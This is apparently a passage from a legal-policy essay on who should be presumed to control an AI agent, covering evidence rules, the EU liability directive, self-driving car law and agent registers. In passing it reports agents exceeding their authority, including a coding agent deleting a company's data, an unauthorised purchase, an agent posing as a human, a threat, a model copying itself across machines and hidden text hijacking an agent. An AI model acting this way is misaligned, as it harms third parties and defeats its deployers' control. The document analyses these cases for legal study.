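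In a call for evidence that closed in April 2025, the UK government suggested a narrower change. According to Mayer Brown, it would keep some form of the presumption for material that a device merely captures, such as text messages, photographs and downloads from phones, and treat software-generated material differently. The government warned that making prosecutors prove that every device worked correctly could slow down cases, including rape cases, which often involve digital evidence.

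Carla's screenshot of the threat would count as captured evidence, and a program's estimate that a hijacker was responsible would count as generated. An agent's log is harder to classify because it can contain both. The time of a login is close to a photograph, while the agent's own summary of its night's work is entirely AI output. Horizon's shortfalls were also calculated from recorded transactions, so any new rule would have to treat a calculated record as generated even when it looks like simple bookkeeping.

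Probable Futures, a research project on AI in law enforcement, argues for a larger change. It would move the burden of proving reliability to the prosecution and the software's developers, because the subpostmasters could not rebut the presumption. That is persuasive where the prosecution relies on the record. But a deployer like Ben also relies on software records when he claims a hijacking, so a rule that applied to everyone would make him prove that his computers worked. A fair rule could require this only for the systems he runs himself.

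### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

American rulemakers have concentrated on evidence that AI produces. In federal courts, an expert's opinion must satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts and a reliable method. A party might avoid that rule by offering a program's output through a witness who only ran the program. In August 2025 the judiciary's evidence committee published a proposed Rule 707 to prevent this. The committee heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence rules agenda book* (2026).

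The committee did not send the rule forward in May 2026. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, explains in Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, that many people thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and that they disagreed about whether a party should always need an expert. The redraft covers only artificial intelligence. It would require a party to notify its opponent and, ordinarily, to have an expert explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though other proof would be allowed in exceptional circumstances.

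The rule would apply only to output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. A login record would fall outside it. A program that scored Ben's account as "93% likely hijacked" would fall inside, and its scores are exactly the kind of evidence that he would want. The draft's accompanying note gives a useful list of what a judge should examine, including:

- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case
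- what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether independent evaluators have tested it and the opponent has access to it
- whether the opponent knows enough about how and why it works.

If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the note advises judges to exclude the result in most cases, unless validation studies show a low error rate. A low error rate would be hard to show for a hijack detector, because validating one requires cases in which investigators already know whether there was a hijacker.

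The committee is also holding in reserve a working draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c). A party who claims that an item is an AI fabrication would first have to bring evidence sufficient to support that finding. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. If Carla's lawyer only suggested that Ben had faked his agent's log, Ben would not have to make that showing. If an expert for Carla found signs that a language model had written the entries, he would, and his own testimony would not ordinarily be enough. The committee saw no urgent need for the rule because only fifteen judges who answered a survey had dealt with deepfake issues.

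Neither rule is close to taking effect. The committee above Furman's sent Rule 707 back for further study in June 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine generated evidence challenges the federal rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. For now, judges must apply the existing rules to AI evidence, and under those rules a technician's certificate can show that a log came from a particular system without showing that the log is accurate.

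### Who has to keep the records

In an agent case, the records are split among several parties. Ben has his instructions and perhaps an action log. The developer knows which version of the model was running and may hold its full reasoning, while customers often see only a summary. The forum has the login history. Trading firms must be able to trace every order to an algorithm and a desk, and Remote ID rules require drones to broadcast their pilots' locations, but no such duty covers Ben's sales agent.

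The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to keep logs, but the duty applies only to *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions or policing. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses.

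Even for a high-risk system, the logs might not settle who was in control. The logs required by Article 12 are meant for spotting risks and monitoring performance, and they don't have to record who gave an instruction. They must identify people only for certain biometric systems, where they must name those who checked a match. The six-month retention period is also short, so if the victim sues in the second year, the deployer may have lawfully deleted everything.

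### Disclosure under the new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, gives a party a reason to keep and produce its records. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not for property or data used only for business. PocketOS could not have used it to claim for its deleted customer data.

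Suppose the agent's threat leaves Carla with a diagnosed anxiety disorder, and she sues the developer. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, within what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The developer can obtain evidence from her on similar terms. Article 10 then creates several rebuttable presumptions in the strict sense:

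| What Carla shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of such a defect | The defect caused the harm |
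| Despite disclosure, technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The presumption for failing to disclose evidence would have changed the Post Office cases if criminal courts had had a similar rule, because withholding the records would have hurt the party that held them. But it presumes a defect, not control. A developer can accept that it controlled its model and still rebut the presumption by showing that the agent was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

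Under the Directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect lies in software or updates within its control. Being able to supply updates is enough for control. *Law at the Speed of AI* also points out that, under Article 7, a court assessing whether a product is defective considers its ability to keep learning after the sale. A developer who updates its model every month therefore gains little by proving that the agent learned to threaten people after Ben bought it. A hijacking would not reduce the developer's liability to Carla either if a security defect had let the hijacker in.

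The disclosure rules apply only to claims under the Directive, so they don't help Ben if Carla sues him instead, as the user of the account. He would have to ask a court to use its ordinary powers to order the developer and the forum to produce their records. He can get some evidence without a court order, because European data protection law gives him a right to a copy of his own personal data, which should include the account's login history. He should ask for it on the morning he finds the threat, before the forum deletes its records as a matter of routine.

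## Proposals for who should be presumed to control an AI agent

Ben's records matter only if the law starts by holding him responsible for the agent, and it could start with the developer instead. Legislators settled the starting point for cars and aircraft long ago. For AI agents, scholars and policy groups have proposed starting with the deployer, the developer, whoever was careless, or the system's own records. Only one of the main proposals is strictly a rebuttable presumption.

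### Starting with the deployer

The simplest rule would presume that the deployer controls the agent, because the deployer decides to use it and usually benefits from it. Natasha Blycha and colleagues come closest to proposing this in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They want an independent register to tie every agent that does anything of consequence to an identified legal person, normally the deployer. They leave open whether that person should be strictly liable, and warn that strict liability would discourage people from using agents if they could not manage and insure the risk.

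The rule is harder to apply when several agents share a job. Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, objects that current thinking assumes a simple chain in which a developer builds a system, a deployer integrates it and a user directs it. Suppose Ben's agent hires a marketing agency's agent, which passes the work to a third company's agent, which then threatens Carla. Ben may not know that the third company exists. Srinivasan wants policymakers to require systems that can trace such handoffs before courts have to improvise. Even without such systems, a presumption against Ben is defensible, because he can find out whom his agent hired more easily than Carla can. The Rome Convention puts aircraft owners in a similar position.

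The deployer may also have less influence over an agent than it seems. A developer can use instructions the user never sees to make a shopping agent favour shops that share revenue with the developer. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) gives this example and reports that the law professor Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow principals". If hidden instructions caused the harm, a presumption against the deployer would be wrong, and only the developer's records could show that.

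### Moving responsibility to the developer

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, would shift responsibility from users to developers as agents become more independent. It sorts agents into five levels. At levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user remains largely liable. Responsibility begins to move at levels 3 and 4. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, and the developer bears more of the liability. The paper counts everyone who shapes the agent's abilities as a developer, including the company that trained the model and the one that connected it to tools. It would often hold them jointly responsible, because a victim cannot tell which of them had decisive control.

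Interface warns that under its own proposal, people might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if they thought they were "off the hook" for the damage. It says users should therefore still have to choose and supervise their agents with care. But an agent's deployer can often decide how much it does alone, whereas a car's manufacturer decides how much of the driving the car can do. MJ Rathbun's deployer made the agent more autonomous by telling it to answer people without asking first, and a rule based on the level of autonomy would have reduced the deployer's responsibility because of that instruction. The levels would have to measure the autonomy that the developer's design encourages, not the settings that a particular deployer chose.

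Gabriel Weil also wants AI companies to answer for their systems' conduct, according to the title and summary of *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026).

### How Britain changed who answers for the driving

Interface took its model from the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The Act defines a *user-in-charge* as someone who is in the car and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it because an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. Under section 47, with some exceptions, the user-in-charge does not commit an offence arising from the way the car is driven, such as running a red light. The user-in-charge keeps a driver's other legal duties.

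According to the law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, each authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company that is responsible for how it drives. A vehicle that can travel with nobody in charge also needs a licensed operator to oversee it. Victims don't have to work out which company was at fault before they receive compensation because, as Interface explains, an earlier Act of 2018 makes the insurer pay first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

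Parliament could excuse the person in the seat because the Act provides information that the old rules lacked:

- Before authorising a vehicle, the government must be satisfied that it can drive itself "safely and legally". The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* ties this test to particular locations and circumstances, so a car may pass on motorways and fail in towns.
- The authorisation must specify how the driver engages and disengages the feature, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.
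- A register names the company responsible for each authorised vehicle.
- The government can demand information from companies, and CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* notes that offences and civil sanctions back up this power.

The main question after an incident is therefore whether the feature was engaged, which a car's records can show. Section 51 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also protects a person who relies on an authorisation that the government has since changed or withdrawn. None of this has been fully tested. The main provisions were not in force when the Act passed, and Carrilho's summary, updated in September 2026, gives 2027 as the government's target for implementation.

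No government tests and authorises AI agents in this way, as Interface acknowledges. Agents also have no clear equivalent of the moment when a driver switches the feature on. The closest is a request for approval. If Ben's agent asks before posting and he agrees, he has control of that post, but if the agent never asks, there is no such moment to record.

### Texas and the ticket for a software driver

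Texas has changed its rule once. Under *S.B. No. 2205* (2017), the owner of the automated driving system was "considered the operator" for the purposes of traffic law, even if that person was not in the vehicle. This deeming rule was awkward because a person who buys a self-driving car may own the hardware while a company owns the software.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) replaced it. Since September 2025, the driving system itself is the operator whenever it is engaged, but the police must issue any citation to the holder of the state's authorisation if the vehicle is running under one, and otherwise to the vehicle's owner. Software can therefore break the traffic law in Texas without being a legal person. The law firm Jones Walker describes a similar idea in an academic paper by Gervais and Nay, who argue that attribution of conduct "can operate without status".

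Since 28 May 2026, a company that carries goods or passengers commercially in Texas without a human driver has needed authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, according to the department's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The applicant must state that its vehicles can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails, and that they have recording devices and insurance. The department must approve an application that meets these requirements, so it checks the paperwork and does not test the vehicles. It can later suspend or restrict an authorisation if a vehicle endangers the public, and police officers can look up whether a vehicle has one.

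If Ann's car runs a red light while she sits behind the wheel with the system engaged, the British Act excuses her, but under Texas law she gets the ticket. Texas needs only a register to identify who is responsible. Because Britain excuses the user, it also needs someone to vouch for the machine. A law that moved responsibility from Ben to his agent's developer would need something closer to the British system.

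### Fault and the cheapest way to prevent harm

Maarten Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven, thinks that AI agents need no new system of liability. In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), he criticises "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive. Courts already decide whether a doctor's treatment caused a patient's decline when nobody can be sure, and he argues that they can handle unpredictable software in similar ways. He would make targeted changes, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American law generally holds a manufacturer liable for such a defect however careful it was, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless.

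But under an ordinary fault rule Carla still has to prove carelessness, using records that Ben and the developer hold. Haykel (2025) suggests easing that burden with a presumption in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The law would presume the developer liable if a victim showed that an injury resulted from an agent's departure from published reliability methods or industry best practice. The developer could rebut the presumption by disproving the departure or, where no standards existed, by showing that it had set up and maintained reasonable safeguards.

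This is a rebuttable presumption in the strict sense, but its trigger is not much easier to prove than fault itself. Haykel lists the lack of clear standards among the main obstacles to suing AI companies. Without standards, a victim cannot prove a departure from them, and the presumption may never arise. It would work better with a simpler trigger, such as the developer's failure to disclose the agent's records. The EU's new Product Liability Directive already uses that trigger to presume a defect. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof, but it has withdrawn the proposal, as the website AIhub notes.

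Haykel defends putting the burden on developers by appealing to the *least-cost avoider* principle, under which liability should fall on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Developers control the design, the training data and the safety measures, while most users lack expertise and have little control. That is a good reason for a general rule, but the cheapest precaution varies from case to case. PocketOS could have kept its access token where the agent would not find it, and Railway could have offered delayed deletion, as it now does. Either might have been cheaper than redesigning the model. A presumption against the developer suits such cases only if the developer can rebut it by showing that someone else could have prevented the harm more cheaply.

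American rules on shared fault can also reduce or bar recovery for people whose own agents harm them. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 on eggs without permission from its user, the journalist Geoffrey Fowler, who had logged it into his grocery account. If a court found Fowler and OpenAI equally at fault, he would recover half the money in 35 states and nothing in 14 others or the District of Columbia, by Haykel's count of the state rules. In four of those 14 states and the District, a claimant even 1% at fault recovers nothing. These rules would not limit Carla's recovery, because she did nothing careless, so a legislature could reasonably protect strangers and users differently.

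### Tracing human choices

*Operational Agency*, by Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang, proposes that courts draw a graph of how people, companies and AI systems influenced one another, then divide the blame among the developer, the deployer, the user and anyone who had adapted the model, without presuming that any particular person was in control. Courts would treat the goals a system was built to pursue as evidence about the people who built it. Rewarding a model for getting around copyright protections would be direct evidence of the developer's intent, while a broad aim such as maximising engagement at all costs might show only recklessness or negligence. If the system's logs contained a prediction of a harm, the developer could not call that harm unforeseeable.

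One risk is that companies would keep fewer logs. The paper's best answer comes from *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case about tugboats without radio receivers. The judge reasoned that a whole industry may be careless in failing to adopt an available device, and a court could apply that reasoning to a developer that chose not to record its system's warnings. The paper is less convincing when it suggests that a developer should be taken to know the risks described in its training data. Data drawn from much of the internet describes almost every kind of wrongdoing, so on that view nearly everything would be foreseeable. The paper leaves the limits to the courts. A logged warning about the particular act would be much better evidence of what the developer knew.

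Tracing also happens too late to replace a presumption, because a court needs records to draw the graph, and a victim usually cannot get them without first finding somebody to sue. At the rebuttal stage, the graph could help Ben show that the developer's choices mattered more than his own.

### Registering agents

Police can trace a speeding car through a register, but an agent can usually be traced only to a made-up account name. Several schemes would record who is behind each agent, supplying the basic fact needed for a presumption of control. *Law at the Speed of AI* surveys most of the schemes below, and The Regulatory Review describes the American bill.

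| Scheme | What it records or would record | Who backs it | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database of high-risk AI | The system and its provider | The EU, through the AI Act | Part of the Act, but probably leaves out most agents |
| Vietnam's draft identification law | Identities for software, which the state could link to its owner or manager | Vietnam | Presented to the National Assembly in October |
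| AI AGENT Act | The user's limited and revocable authorisation, and the agent's actions | US Senator Mark Warner | A bill, introduced this year |
| Identity and authorisation for agents | Not yet settled | NIST, the US standards agency | Early work |
| Tiered registration | An identifier, then the deployer, function and permissions, then a bond | Kevin Werbach, in a 2026 law review article | An academic proposal |
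| "Registered AI entities" | Spending limits, expiry date and a log of actions | Avishka Wickramaratna, for Ledger's research arm | A proposal from September |
| Autonomy Under Law Architecture | The responsible person and the agent's authority | Blycha and colleagues | A proposal, with published technical protocols |

Digital identity systems now in force can verify who Ben is, and some can identify his company, but none can show another business that a particular agent is his and is acting within the limits he set. Werbach's scheme would encourage deployers to register by offering them some protection from liability, and victims could claim against the bond in its top tier. Blycha and colleagues would go further, with software that checks an agent's authority before each important act and can block the act. Their plan depends partly on protocols that one company, Nooriam, developed and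 currently maintains, although they envisage an independent standards body taking these over.

### Privacy, evasion and false entries

A public list of agents and their owners would expose people with good reasons for anonymity, such as someone using an agent to run a support forum for abuse victims. *Law at the Speed of AI* instead proposes a "name-blind" register. It need not reveal the contents of contracts or conversations, and its keeper would owe a duty of confidentiality to a court or regulator. American drone rules use a similar compromise for identification numbers. This approach protects privacy well enough if courts control who gets access.

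Evasion is harder to prevent. People who mean harm will not register, and neither will an agent that copies itself. The paper cites an Anthropic experiment in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials, though the researchers had made the machines trivial to break into. It argues that other businesses would refuse to deal with unregistered agents, which would then struggle to obtain money, data or computing power. That would work only once most businesses took part. An agent could also pass the check by posing as a human customer, as Ben's agent did when it invented Maya.

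False entries are also a risk, as the Romet case showed for cars. A thief could easily register many agents under one stolen identity, so registration should be only a starting point for deciding who controls an agent. The person named should be able to challenge the registration without having to identify the thief.

### A sample presumption

The rule below is an illustration, not an existing law.

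| Part of the rule | Wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The claimant proves that an AI agent did the act, and that it was registered to the defendant or working through the defendant's account. |
| Presumed person | The law presumes that the defendant could have limited and stopped the agent. |
| Effect | In a civil claim, the defendant carries the burden of persuasion on this point. The claimant must still prove everything else, such as carelessness. The rule does not apply in criminal cases. |
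| Grounds of rebuttal | The defendant proves that (a) somebody else had registered the agent in the defendant's name without consent, or had taken it over by agreement; (b) a third party had hijacked it despite reasonable security; or (c) the developer had left the defendant no way to limit or stop it, in which case the presumption falls on the developer. Surprise at the act is not a ground. |

The rule presumes that the deployer had the power to limit and stop the agent, not that it chose the particular act. Ground (c) draws on the British driving law, but requires the deployer to prove that control had shifted to someone else.

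*Exceeding authority.* Suppose a car rental firm sues PocketOS over the bookings it lost when the coding agent deleted the data. The agent was working through PocketOS's account, so the presumption applies. PocketOS could argue that nobody can stop a deletion that takes nine seconds, but it could have kept the token out of the agent's reach beforehand. It would probably fail on ground (c) for the same reason. The presumption therefore stands, and the rental firm does not have to prove that PocketOS was in charge. It still has to prove that PocketOS was careless, and it might recover nothing for a purely financial loss.

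*Hijacking.* Suppose a stranger's hidden text made Ben's agent threaten Carla. Ben relies on ground (b), and a copy of the text and repeated reruns of the agent may well satisfy the court that it was hijacked. Strictly, he could still have switched the agent off, so this ground excuses him without disproving the presumed control. He must also prove that his security was reasonable, which is harder if he let the agent read any forum post and reply without a filter. If he succeeds, Carla may be left with a claim against a stranger nobody can find. A legislature could avoid that by deleting ground (b), but Ben could then be liable for a stranger's act however careful he had been.
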